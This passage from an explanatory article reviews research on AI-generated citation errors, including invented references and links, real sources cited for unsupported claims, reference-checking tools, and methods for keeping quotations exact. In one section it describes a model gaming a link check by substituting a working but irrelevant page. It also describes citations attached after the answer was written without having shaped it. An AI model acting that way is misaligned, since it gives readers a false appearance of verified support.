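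The separate step worked better, raising the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It damaged 0.8% of the fields that had been right, compared with 4.8% when the models searched and looked up records in the same step. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that doing both at once overloads the model.

According to the published procedure, the separate step looked up each paper by the address or DOI in the researchers' own data, whereas the model in the combined version had to find one itself. This may also have helped the separate step. Someone who starts with only a title will probably see a smaller improvement.

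The researchers had also built much of their answer key with clibib, so they were partly testing the program against its own output. To see whether this affected the result, they looked only at the three fields where they had compared the key with independent databases. The gain there was slightly larger than in the full set, so the overlap probably didn't inflate the result.

After the correction, more than a fifth of the entries still contained an error, partly because the model wrote out the revised entry itself and sometimes left a field empty. Software that replaced the entry with the database record would avoid this, but it would also lose any correct details missing from the record. It is probably best to copy the record and have the model suggest additions separately for a person to check.

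### Dead and invented links

Outside academic writing, a citation is often just a link. In another paper from April 2026, Rao and colleagues tested about 23,000 links that ten models had given in answer to 100 research questions. Eight were chatbots, most or all with web search, and two were deep research agents, which search many times and then write a long report.

Depending on the model, between 5% and 18% of links failed. Between 3% and 13% of links also had no record in the web archive, so the model had probably invented them.

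The agents apparently invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the chatbots, mostly because of Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight chatbots. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent blends parts of addresses it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's may be restricted to pages it has visited. They couldn't test either idea without access to the companies' systems.

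They also collected 168,021 links from three newer models, which answered 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields. About 8% of these links failed. But the researchers took the links from the search results that the companies' software returned, not from the text of the answers. The 8% therefore measures how many dead pages the search tools return, and the share in the answers might be higher or lower.

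#### Correcting the links

To correct the links, the researchers gave the three newer models a tool called urlhealth, which tests a link and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. The models answered 435 of the expert questions again and could check and replace their links as they went. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

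The improvement is large, but the researchers' summary figure of "under 1%" is too optimistic for GPT-5.1. In their detailed results, they classed 0.6% of its links as dead and another 1.8% as probably invented. Those results may include links that the model proposed and later dropped, which would explain the difference. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, because of paywalls, blocks on automated visitors and similar obstacles. When the researchers opened 600 such links from their earlier collection in a real browser, 89% led to a working site.

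A model also has to act on what the tool reports. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. In the end, 7.5% of its links still failed, and 48 invented links remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction.

A link check by itself can also make a citation worse. If the tool reports that a link is dead, the model can pass the check by substituting any working page on the same subject, even one that doesn't support the answer. That error is harder to notice than a dead link, which at least shows the reader that something is wrong. Rao and colleagues measured whether pages existed but didn't test whether the replacements supported the answers.

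### Real sources that don't support the claim

Legal research tools search collections of real cases, so they should rarely invent one. Yet in a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues found that the tools they tested made errors in 17% to 33% of their answers. A legal tool can invent a case, as ChatGPT did in *Mata v. Avianca*, but it can also cite a real case for something the court didn't decide, so that range is not a rate of invented cases.

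Suppose a lawyer asks whether employers must pay staff for the time it takes to put on protective clothing. The search tool returns a real opinion in which the judge describes an employee's argument and then rejects it. If the tool presents that argument as the ruling, the lawyer gets a correct citation to a real case but a false account of the law.

The same thing happens outside law. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. They also cite an earlier evaluation that used the same 100 research questions as their own study, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent to 94% for Claude with search. The products have changed since then, but all the tested systems had access to real sources.

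Retrieval can replace an invented reference with an unsupported citation of a real paper, partly because search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, not by whether they support a particular answer. A paper that found more dosing errors on the third night and a paper that found no difference cover the same subject in much the same words, so they will probably rank close together. A model that might otherwise have invented a source for the first finding may then cite the second paper for it.

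### Citations added after the answer

A source can also support a sentence without having influenced it. For example, a model may have learned during training that nurses make more dosing errors on consecutive nights. It writes that sentence from its weights, then finds a matching paper in the search results and cites it. The citation is correct, since the paper exists and supports the claim, but the model would have written the same sentence without it.

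Wallat and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation. They distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the document influenced what the model wrote. Rao and colleagues report that Wallat's team found up to 57% of the citations in answers with retrieval were post-rationalised. That figure is a maximum, not an average.

OpenScholar does something similar by design. In its last step, the model looks for claims without a citation and attaches a passage that supports them. This can be acceptable. A human author may also write a sentence from general knowledge and then look for a good source, and that is fine if the author reads the source and would change the sentence if the source contradicted it.

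Adding citations after the text is written doesn't seem to make them less accurate. Rao and colleagues describe a comparison in which human reviewers found hallucinations in 41% of cases when the model cited as it wrote, and in 37% when it added the citations afterwards. Both rates are high, and the difference is small.

The model might have written the same sentence even if the paper had reported a different result. To test this, a developer can edit the retrieved paper so that it reports no difference between the nights, then rerun the question. If the answer changes, the model was using the paper. If the model writes the same sentence and cites the edited paper, the original citation was correct only because the model's memory happened to match the paper.

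A record of what the system fetched shows that the model was given the paper, but not that the answer came from it.

### When the search finds nothing

Retrieval doesn't remove any tendency to guess that a model may have learned in training. If a search returns nothing, the model can still generate a reference from its weights unless the software prevents it.

In the BibTeX study, 11.1% of the clibib lookups that GPT-5 and Claude made during their searches found no record. The rate was 18.2% for AI papers, which include many preprints and workshop papers, and 2.8% for quantum computing. After a failed lookup, the model kept the entry it had put together from its web search. For the 2.1% of papers that never had a successful lookup, the user got an unchecked entry in the same format as the checked ones, so the failure was easy to miss. The software could identify these entries and could easily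 have labelled them.

A stricter system would print only references that have a database record. This would eliminate fabricated references, except any that had got into the database, but it would also exclude some real but obscure works. The model could still guess. In Szeider's experiment, the model could output only records that exist in DBLP, and when a description fitted several papers it usually picked one. It left out 1.6% of the entries and gave the wrong paper for 15.7%.

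A strict system, which can cite only the papers its search returns, will still guess about evidence when it is under pressure to cite. If the search returns ten papers and none supports the claim, the model can't invent an eleventh, but it can cite the closest match. This replaces a fabricated reference with an unsupported citation, which takes longer to detect. To avoid both errors, the model has to be able to leave the claim without a source or drop it, and retrieval alone does not encourage either.

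## Checking references before anyone relies on them

Checking the finished reference list works whether a model, a database or an author introduced the error. A program can do most of the checking: it extracts each reference, puts it into a standard form, searches several indexes, compares titles, opens the identifier and compares the remaining fields. The last step, testing whether the source supports the sentence that cites it, is much harder to automate.

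### Extracting and normalising the reference

If the author's BibTeX file is available, the checker should start from it, because its fields are already separate. With a PDF, software has to work out where each reference begins and which words are the title. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a program that does this, often missed references after a page break. It extracted only about 10 references from some papers that had 50. A checker can't flag a reference it never extracted, so it should compare the number it extracted with the number in the paper.

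Li and colleagues' checker, CiteTracer, reads each reference with text recognition software and then has a language model reread it. With the language model, 98.2% of author lists were correct, compared with 85.6% with fixed rules. Also showing the model an image of the reference raised accuracy on identifiers from 93.1% to 96.5%. But the model may silently correct a mistake that the checker is supposed to find.

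Normalising removes differences that don't matter, such as those in capitals, punctuation, initials and DOI format. Without it, a program would report a mismatch whenever an author abbreviated a conference's name. But normalising shouldn't involve guesswork. "Kate" and "Katherine" may be the same author, but bibliographic records seldom confirm it, so CiteTracer leaves such cases to a person.

### Searching more than one index

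One search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a reference is fake, so CiteTracer tries several sources, starting with those that take the fewest resources. It checks the references it has already verified, then follows any links in the reference, then queries eight scholarly sources at once, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is real. Sending many queries at once can trigger an index's rate limits, and the program then has to record that the search failed rather than that it found nothing.

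CiteAudit, the checker by Shi and colleagues, also stores the references it has verified. It accepts a new reference without searching for it if the similarity to a stored one is above 0.92 out of 1. This saves time, but it could let through a copy of a stored reference with one digit of the year changed.

Books, reports and court opinions cause many false alarms because scholarly indexes cover books and reports patchily and generally leave out court opinions. A checker should look for a book in library catalogues, a report on the website of the body that issued it, and a case in a legal database. A case citation identifies the case by the volume and page of the law report, so the checker has to open that page and compare the names of the parties with those in the citation.

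A search can find the right paper and still return wrong details. Semantic Scholar lists one real paper as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", without the last three words of its title. Sakai and colleagues found a wrong arXiv number that had spread from such databases to hundreds of citations. Two indexes that agree may have copied the same mistake, so the publisher's page is better evidence than a second index.

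### How close a title has to be

Requiring an exact match would flag every typing error, so checkers calculate how similar two titles are. Sakai and colleagues count the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other:

> similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer title)

They flag a reference if no title in the databases scores 0.9 or more. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit by M. Z. Naser, uses a combined score instead. The title counts for up to 60 points, based on the share of distinct words the two versions of the title have in common. The authors and the year count for up to 20 each, and a total of 80 confirms the reference.

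The paper with the shortened title shows how the two rules differ. Its full title has 86 characters and ends in "natural language generation tasks". Any detail not mentioned in the table is correct.

| What the reference contains | Character similarity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| The title without its last three words | 0.70, flagged | 89, accepted |
| The full title with "small" instead of "large" | 0.94, accepted | 90, accepted |
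| The exact title with invented authors | 1.00, accepted | 80, accepted |

The combined score is less likely to reject a real paper with a shortened title. Both rules accept invented authors and titles that describe different research, so the program still has to compare the other fields.

The choice of cutoff can also change a model's measured fabrication rate. In Naser's audit, Claude Haiku 4.5 has a hallucination rate of 56.8% with a cutoff of 80, the highest of the ten models, but 22.8% with a cutoff of 65. A model with web search rechecked 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 of them real, so the stricter cutoff mostly added real papers to the count of fabricated ones. A cutoff is a poor way to decide which references are fake, though it is a reasonable way to choose which ones a person should check.

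### The identifier and the other fields

Opening the identifier is most useful after the title search, when the program has a record to compare with the page. CiteTracer opens links earlier because this takes few resources, but it then compares the page with every field of the reference, so a working link to the wrong paper doesn't count as confirmation. If a paywall stops the program from reading the page, the identifier is unchecked but not necessarily wrong.

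Each field can match the record, contradict it or be missing from it. CiteTracer reports a page number as an error only if some record contradicts it. Otherwise it marks the reference as unresolved.

### When most references are real

Suppose a checker catches 90% of fake references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. The share of its flags that are correct depends on how common fakes are among the references it checks. The table applies this checker to published papers, using the Lancet audit's rate of one fake in 24,000, and to raw model output with 35% fakes, roughly the rate for the newest models in the biomedical test.

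| | Published papers | Raw model output |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 2,400,000 | 1,000 |
| Fakes among them | 100 | 350 |
| Fakes flagged | 90 | 315 |
| Real references flagged | 23,999 | 6 or 7 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.4% | 98% |
| Fakes not flagged | 10 | 35 |

The checker is equally good in both columns, but real references are so common in the first that the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90 fakes. If a person took five minutes to check each flag, a publisher would need about 2,000 hours to find those 90.

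The estimate of one in 24,000 is probably too low. If the true rate is closer to the other estimate for biomedical papers, one in 370, about one flag in five is correct. That is far better, but a flag still wouldn't justify accusing anyone. A paper with 40 real references would also have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, so a publisher that rejected every flagged paper would reject about a third of such papers.

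A publisher should therefore ask the author about any flagged reference. An author who has the paper can send a copy in a minute, while someone else might spend an hour looking for it. This is also a reason to check references at submission, when the author is still available and corrections are easy to make.

When a writer checks a draft full of references from a chatbot, by contrast, nearly every flag is right, so it makes sense to remove a flagged reference unless the writer can find the work. The greater danger is trusting the references that the checker passes. About one in 19 of them is fake, so the writer has to open those too. Most drafts fall between these extremes. If 5% of the references are fake, 83% of the flags are right.

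Sakai and colleagues' program produced many false alarms on real papers. It flagged only 4,104 of 741,656 references (0.55%), but these were spread over 2,950 papers. A manual check confirmed a nonexistent reference in 295 of those papers, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms.

The more flags a paper had, the more likely it was to contain a confirmed fake. Confirmed fakes appeared in 5% of papers with one flag, 41% of those with three, 61% of those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more. But two thirds of the papers with confirmed fakes had only one or two flags, so a publisher that checked only papers with several flags would miss most of them. The pattern also may not hold in other fields. Computational linguists mostly cite indexed papers, whereas an honest historian who cites archives and old pamphlets could get a dozen flags.

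### A checker that names the wrong field

CiteTracer is designed to identify the mistake as well as flag the reference. It compares the fields, then sends any case that fixed rules can't settle to one of three language-model judges. One handles harmless differences, another apparent errors, and the third cases that the evidence can't settle. The judge chooses from 12 codes, such as a wrong title, a wrong year or an author's nickname.

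Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 2,450 references made from genuine ones. They introduced an error in one field of 1,156 references and kept 1,023 correct, though many of these had abbreviations or shortened author lists. The other 271 had nicknames or details that no index could confirm. Working from BibTeX files, CiteTracer assigned the right code to 97.1% of the references. It missed 2 of the 1,156 errors and called 34 of the 1,023 correct references (3.3%) hallucinated. When it read PDFs instead, that share rose to 6.8%.

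Given the same task, GPT-5.5 caught 1,118 of the 1,156 errors, nearly as many as CiteTracer. It did much worse on the 271 unresolvable references, labeling 174 of them hallucinated, while CiteTracer labeled none that way. CiteTracer's separate judges seem to explain the difference. When Li and colleagues replaced them with one general judge, its score for unresolved cases, which combines precision and recall, fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

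CiteTracer also checked 957 references that conference chairs had rejected as fabricated, mostly from submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It labeled 929 of them hallucinated and the other 28 unresolved. The set contained no genuine references, so a program that labeled every reference hallucinated would have scored 100%.

The false-alarm rate of 3.3% matters more in practice, because at that rate a paper with 40 genuine references would have a 74% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary references may be easier to check than the test ones, but Li and colleagues want a person to verify every flag before an editor acts on it.

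### CiteAudit

CiteAudit works in a similar way but labels each reference real or fake. Shi and colleagues tested it on two sets of references. One had 3,586 real references and 2,500 fakes that they generated by altering real ones. The other came from actual manuscripts and had 2,889 real references and 467 with naturally occurring errors.

| Checker | Generated set: fakes caught | Generated set: real ones flagged | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: real ones flagged |
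|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |

CiteAudit has the best balance on both sets. The share of its flags that were right fell from 94.7% on the generated set to 74.9% on the manuscripts, mostly because fakes made up 41% of the generated set and only 14% of the manuscript set. If 41% of the manuscript set had been fake, about 93% of its flags would have been right at the same error rates. Where one reference in 24,000 is fake, those error rates would make about one flag in 1,300 right.

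The chatbots' results are more worrying because their false-alarm rates changed so much from one set of references to the other. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the real references in the generated set but nearly half of those in the manuscripts. Shi and colleagues noticed that chatbots don't reliably search even when told to, which may partly explain this.

They argue that their generated fakes resemble natural ones because GPTZero caught 72.4% of both. But that comparison leaves out the real references, for which GPTZero's false-alarm rate rose from 17% to 47%. Anyone choosing a checker should test it on genuine references from their own field, in the format the checker will receive.

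### Shortcuts that need no database

Naser's audit also tested ways to filter references without looking them up. It covered 69,557 citations from ten models, on topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology.

The first filter is agreement between models. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real work. This rose to 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more. Repeating the request to one model works similarly. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

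The improvement from 16.5% to 95.6% sounds larger than it is, because about 58% of all the models' citations, not 16.5%, matched a real work. The audit also included prompts that supplied a list of real papers to choose from. If the agreement figures include those answers, some of the agreement came from the list rather than the models' memory.

Agreement also favours famous papers. Three models will all name a standard work, but perhaps only one will name the obscure study that answers the question, and the filter discards it. Models can also agree on a mistake, because they are trained on much of the same text. Models from one developer overlap even more. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54% of their combined titles in common, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs. A plausible invented title can appear with the same authors every time, as GPT-4's operations research book did. Even when the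 title is right, agreement on it doesn't confirm the year or the DOI, or that the paper supports the claim.

The other filter is a classifier that uses only the text of the reference, from which it takes 27 features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. It scored 0.876, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On models it hadn't seen in training, it averaged 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o mini. Hallucinated citations tended to list fewer authors, and only 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones.

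The classifier is fast enough to use for choosing which references to look up first, but a real paper by a single author can easily look suspicious. It was trained on labels based on the strict cutoff of 80, which counted many real papers as hallucinated, so it may partly have learned to recognise references that are hard to match.

The audit included 3,030 answers to prompts that explicitly told the models not to cite anything, and none contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that models fabricate citations in response to requests for sources, not because of an intrinsic tendency. But the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction, not what they would do if the prompt didn't mention citations.

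### Whether the source supports the sentence

A reference can pass every earlier step and still mislead. Aaron Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus and Elicit and found that these tools almost never invent a paper. The remaining problems were small metadata errors from the underlying index and real papers cited for claims they don't support. CiteAudit would miss the second kind of error.

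Programs usually check whether a passage supports a claim by testing for entailment, which means that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. A judge, normally a language model, decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose a draft states that nurses make more dosing errors on a third consecutive night shift, so hospitals should limit them to two in a row, and cites one paper at the end.

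1. The program splits the sentence into a finding and a recommendation, and has to decide which of them the citation covers. The paper may support the finding and not discuss what hospitals should do.
2. It picks the passages most likely to be relevant. If it has only the abstract, it may miss the evidence.
3. The judge compares each passage with the claim. If the passage reports more errors only among newly qualified nurses, it supports a narrower claim than the one in the draft. A strict judge would reject the citation, and a lenient one would accept it.
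4. The program combines the answers. One supporting passage may seem sufficient, but a later section may report that the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for staffing levels.

The judge can also err by relying on prior knowledge instead of the passage. If the claim is true and familiar, the judge may accept a passage that doesn't establish it.

How often judges err depends on the material and on how strict they are, so no single error rate will fit every field. In the MASK honesty test, where the task is simpler, automatic labels agreed with human labels about 86% of the time. If a support judge did as well on a draft where 20 of 100 citations were unsupported, it would catch 17 of them and miss three. It would also flag 11 of the 80 good citations, so about four in ten of its flags would be wrong.

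A better judge would reduce these errors, but somebody would still have to read the source. The judge is given only the passages that the program selected, and the decisive sentence may be somewhere else. People also disagree about how much a writer may simplify a finding, so some cases have no right answer. The program can still save the reader time by showing the passage it relied on. If that passage clearly supports the claim, confirming it takes a minute. If the program finds no such passage, the reader has to go through the paper, because the program may have missed one.

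### Who does the checking

The writer can best check a reference, because he or she knows which work was meant and what it was supposed to show. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, publishers had not yet responded to 98.4% of the papers in which the Lancet audit found fabricated references. The auditors recommend automated checks before peer review and screening of papers already published.

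Some conferences and repositories now punish authors for fabricated references. The chairs of ICLR 2026 rejected 647 submissions without review for this reason. On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Invented references are one of his examples. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator must flag the paper and a section chair must confirm the evidence, and that authors can appeal.

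Dietterich announced that after a ban, authors would need a reputable peer-reviewed venue to accept any paper before they could post it on arXiv. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026) in July. He said arXiv imposes this condition in "a number of cases" and typically lifts it after three such papers. All co-authors normally share responsibility, unless somebody added their names without consent. arXiv leaves collaborations of thousands to find and punish the person who posted the paper.

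Requiring two people to agree is sensible because automatic flags are often wrong. But a nonexistent reference isn't always evidence of AI use, since an author could have copied it from Google Scholar. That author failed to check the source, but arXiv's rule is about unchecked model output. Partly for this reason, Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties and would rather give authors a tool to check their references before they submit.

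The ban is also difficult to enforce. Times Higher Education reports this objection in its headline, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, and Gault (2026) reports that arXiv submissions have doubled in two years and that arXiv has begun to limit their rate because its moderators can't keep up. The moderators are unlikely to have time to read the cited papers, so the ban gives authors a strong reason to check that their references exist, but much less reason to check that those references support what they wrote.

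## Keeping quotations exact and correctly attributed

A model that writes out a quotation may smooth the wording or drop a word, even when it has the source text. A program can avoid this risk by copying the words directly from the source.

### Letting software insert the words

Anthropic offers developers a feature that separates choosing a passage from copying it. According to its documentation, Anthropic's *Citations*, it works roughly as follows:

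1. The developer supplies documents, and software divides their text into sentences.
2. Claude answers in its own words and adds citations in a compact standard format.
3. Software turns each citation into a position in a document and returns the text at that position in a separate field.

In the documentation's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When a user asks about the colours, the answer's statement about the grass comes with a quotation of the document's first sentence and its position, characters 0 to 20. The model can still pick the wrong sentence, but the quotation will match the document exactly.

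Willison credits Matt Yeung with an earlier version of this idea, called "Deterministic Quoting", which took a lot of careful prompting and code to build. In a testimonial published by Anthropic, Thomson Reuters says that its own citation system for its legal assistant, CoCounsel, was also hard to build and maintain.

The protection covers only the separate field. Claude can also put quotation marks in its own sentences, and the words between them may not match the source. A developer who wants exact quotations therefore has to print the copied text from the field and keep the model's own quotations out of the answer.

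The feature may also return few citations or none if a prompt asks only for structured data, even though the request succeeds. In May 2026, Anthropic described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The current documentation omits that sentence, though this doesn't show that the software has changed.

The copy is also only as accurate as the text the software extracts. A scanned PDF without extractable text can't be cited. If somebody first runs the scan through text recognition, the feature will copy any misread words.

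### Restricting what the model can write

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, DeepMind's question-answering system. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to a model with 280 billion parameters. The model then wrote a claim, the title of a page and a supporting quotation, separated by markers.

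The markers determined when the software restricted the model's choice of tokens. The model could use any token in the claim, but the title had to match that of a supplied page. Inside the quotation, the software blocked every token that didn't continue a passage in those pages. If the only matching passage reads "nurses often make mistakes", a model that has written "nurses" can continue with "often" or end the quotation, but it can't skip to "make".

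Without this restriction, about 75% of the trained model's quotations were exact. The restriction was a prototype with missing features, so the researchers also penalised inexact quotations during training.

An exact quotation can still not support the claim it accompanies. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in the poem "9-3", GopherCite gave a date in 1977 and quoted lyrics that contain no date.

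*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared restriction with two alternatives. One only asked the model to copy exactly. The other let it write freely, then replaced its quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how closely the quoted passages matched the correct evidence.

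Making quotations exact doesn't reliably help a model choose the right words to quote. On general-knowledge questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 12.8 when asked to copy, 55.1 with restriction and 61.9 with replacement. But on biomedical questions, Gemma-3-12B scored higher when asked to copy (28.8) than with restriction (20.8) or replacement (20.9).

Replacing a model's quotation with the source's exact wording can also leave a claim beside a quotation that contradicts it. Suppose a model claims that tired nurses make mistakes and supports this with "nurses make mistakes", but the source reads "nurses rarely make mistakes". The two sentences share three of four words, which is above the researchers' cutoff of 0.7, so the software would print the source's sentence beside the claim.

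### Comparing the quotation with its source

A program can also check a quotation after the model has written it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, accept three kinds of match:

- An exact match has the same characters as the source.
- A normalised match may differ in capitals, spacing, types of dash and the shape of quotation marks.
- An elided match may contain an ellipsis, provided that the fragments around it appear in the source in the same order.

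Suppose the invented paper on night shifts contains this sentence:

> By the third night – and sometimes sooner – even the ward’s best nurses often make mistakes in simple arithmetic.

The model quotes it as follows:

> By the third night ... even the ward's best nurses make mistakes in simple arithmetic.

A checker that combines the three rules would do this:

1. It searches for the whole quotation and finds nothing.
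2. It normalises both texts, so the straight apostrophe in "ward's" now matches the curly one. The quotation still fails because of the ellipsis.
3. It splits the quotation at the ellipsis. The source contains the first fragment but not the second.
4. It finds the closest passage and marks the difference, which is the missing word "often".
5. It restores the source's wording, or sends the quotation back to the writer.

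The ellipsis is fair, because the omitted words add little. The missing "often" turns a common problem into a universal one.

The elided rule can accept misquotations that contain ellipses. If a paper reports that nurses "did not make more dosing errors on the third night", a model could replace "not" with an ellipsis, and both fragments would still match if they were long enough. The rule also ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, so it would accept "The managers ... never ... read the warnings" even if "never" appeared nowhere in the source. Few quotations in the researchers' test had ellipses, but a general checker should test every fragment and show a person what each ellipsis removed.

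#### Why "nearly the same" isn't good enough

A similarity score is useful for finding the original passage, but it shouldn't decide whether a quotation is exact. *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) labels a quotation "exact" if its similarity to a passage is at least 0.8. By that measure, the fragment without "often" scores 0.95 against the original. It would also pass the stricter 0.9 cutoff that some checkers use for paper titles.

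The same program can also reject perfect quotations, because it compares the quotation with the whole passage. A perfect quotation of 68 characters from a passage of 1,500 scores only about 0.09, which counts as inaccurate. Searching for the quotation within the passage would avoid this.

A language model is a poor substitute for such a search. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect legal citations that point to the wrong page of the right case. The 11 model configurations caught between 36.5% and 60.6% of these errors. Most of the altered citations came with verbatim quotations, so searching the cited page for the quoted words would probably have exposed many of them.

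#### Translations and transcripts

Comparing characters can't verify a translation. Suppose Okafor wrote "Kopfrechnen leidet oft zuerst" and an English article translates this as "Mental arithmetic often suffers first." The translation is good, but it shares hardly any text with the original. The system should check the German sentence against its source and print the English, labeled as a translation, ideally with the German beside it. Someone who reads German then has to confirm that the English keeps the meaning, including "often". Translating the English back into German can't replace this check, because even a faithful translation can easily produce different German words.

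*TimeStampEval* (2025) points out that a written record and an automatic transcript of the same speech may differ, so a quotation can match one but not the other. The recording should settle any difference that matters. If only an edited record exists, the quotation should cite that record.

### How well current models copy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave 14 models sections of four clinical guidelines and asked them to support each claim with a short verbatim quotation. The table shows results for five of the models. The first two columns give shares of all quotations, and the last gives the share of claims in which verified quotations supported every detail.

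| Model | Exact quotations | Exact, normalised or elided | Claims fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.5% | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 66.2% | 13.2% |

The best models copied almost perfectly without any restriction, so inserting or restricting the words matters most for weaker models. But the conditions were favourable because most quotations were short and the guidelines always contained the answers, since the researchers had a model write the 222 questions from them. Longer passages may be harder to copy. In an example from *TimeStampEval*, GPT-5 had to return the last three sentences of a speaker's passage but joined pieces from different places instead.

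The last column shows a different problem, in which the quoted text supports only part of a claim. Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the guideline text it quoted mentioned only the aspirin and its purpose. When the researchers had another model look for missing evidence in the sections Opus 5 had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Opus 5 had usually read the evidence it needed but quoted too little of it. Telling models to support every point helped most of them but didn't eliminate the problem.

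### Quoting from memory

A model without the source text has to rely on what it memorised. Weller and colleagues tried to encourage copying with prompts that name a trusted collection of texts. Their best prompt was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia."

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, tested this prompt against a training method called Quote-Tuning. Both rely on the QUIP-Score, which measures how much of an answer appears word for word in a chosen collection:

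> QUIP-Score = 25-character sequences found in the collection ÷ all 25-character sequences in the answer

Quote-Tuning uses this score to train a model without anyone having to label its answers. The researchers had the model answer each question several times, then paired a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. For training, they used 20,000 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

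| Method, using Llama 2 7B Chat | QUIP-Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| No change | 34.9 |
| Prompt naming Wikipedia | 36.2 |
| Best of 32 answers by QUIP-Score | 50.4 |
| Quote-Tuning | 54.5 |

The prompt hardly helped, while training raised the score by more than half. On separate questions from an online forum, Quote-Tuning raised the score from 26.8 to 41.4. The trained model also gave more answers that were both truthful and informative on TruthfulQA (51.5%, up from 46.6%), probably because Wikipedia is more reliable than much of the model's other training data.

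The score of 54.5 covers the whole answer, which may contain no quotation marks and name no source, so it isn't the percentage of quotations that were exact. Small errors also lower the score only slightly. A 200-character passage with one wrong letter in the middle still scores about 86, because the error affects only 25 of its 176 sequences. And since each sequence can come from a different article, an answer can score well by joining pieces of text that never appeared together.

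Language models may slightly misquote a passage much more often than they reproduce it exactly. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) estimated that Llama 2 70B had a 0.07% chance of reproducing one passage from Virginia Woolf's *Orlando* exactly, but a 41% chance of coming within five edits. One passage can't give a general rate, but a model may remember a passage quite well and still misquote it nearly every time, so even a familiar line needs checking against the original text.

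### When the words are exact and the quotation is still wrong

None of these methods establishes who said the words. A news article may name a minister in one sentence and quote her in the next, so a system that copies only the second sentence loses the speaker. For transcripts, Anthropic's feature lets developers supply their own blocks of text instead of single sentences, so they can keep each speaker's name and words in the same block.

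The model may leave out the author's name even when the prompt includes it. When Berman and colleagues added the authors' names to their prompts about context, GPT-5.1 still failed to give the right name for about 4% of one set of quotations. Llama 4 Maverick failed for 15% to 26%, depending on the authors' race and gender. Software can avoid this by printing the stored name next to the quotation.

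The stored name can also be wrong, because writers quote each other. The passages that Llama 2 reproduced from Woolf's *Orlando* were her quotations from other texts, so crediting them to her would be a mistake. Before crediting a passage to a document's author, a checker should look for quotation marks, indented text or a note that names someone else.

Context is harder to check because a genuine passage may not mean what it seems to mean. GopherCite answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters found 59.3% of one version's answers to TruthfulQA questions plausible and supported by their quotations, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Many TruthfulQA questions are likely to prompt such mistakes, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

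A quotation can also end too early. If a judge writes that an argument "has some force, but it fails", a system that quotes only "has some force" copies the words exactly but reverses the judge's meaning. Printing the sentences before and after the quotation would let readers catch this and many similar cases. But a judge may reject an argument several pages after describing it, so somebody has to read further when the quotation is important. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model search for quotations that count against the claim.

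### Tracing a famous saying

With a famous saying, there is often no named document to compare it with, and the task is to find one. The supposed Voltaire line about defending to the death your right to say something shows how to do it:

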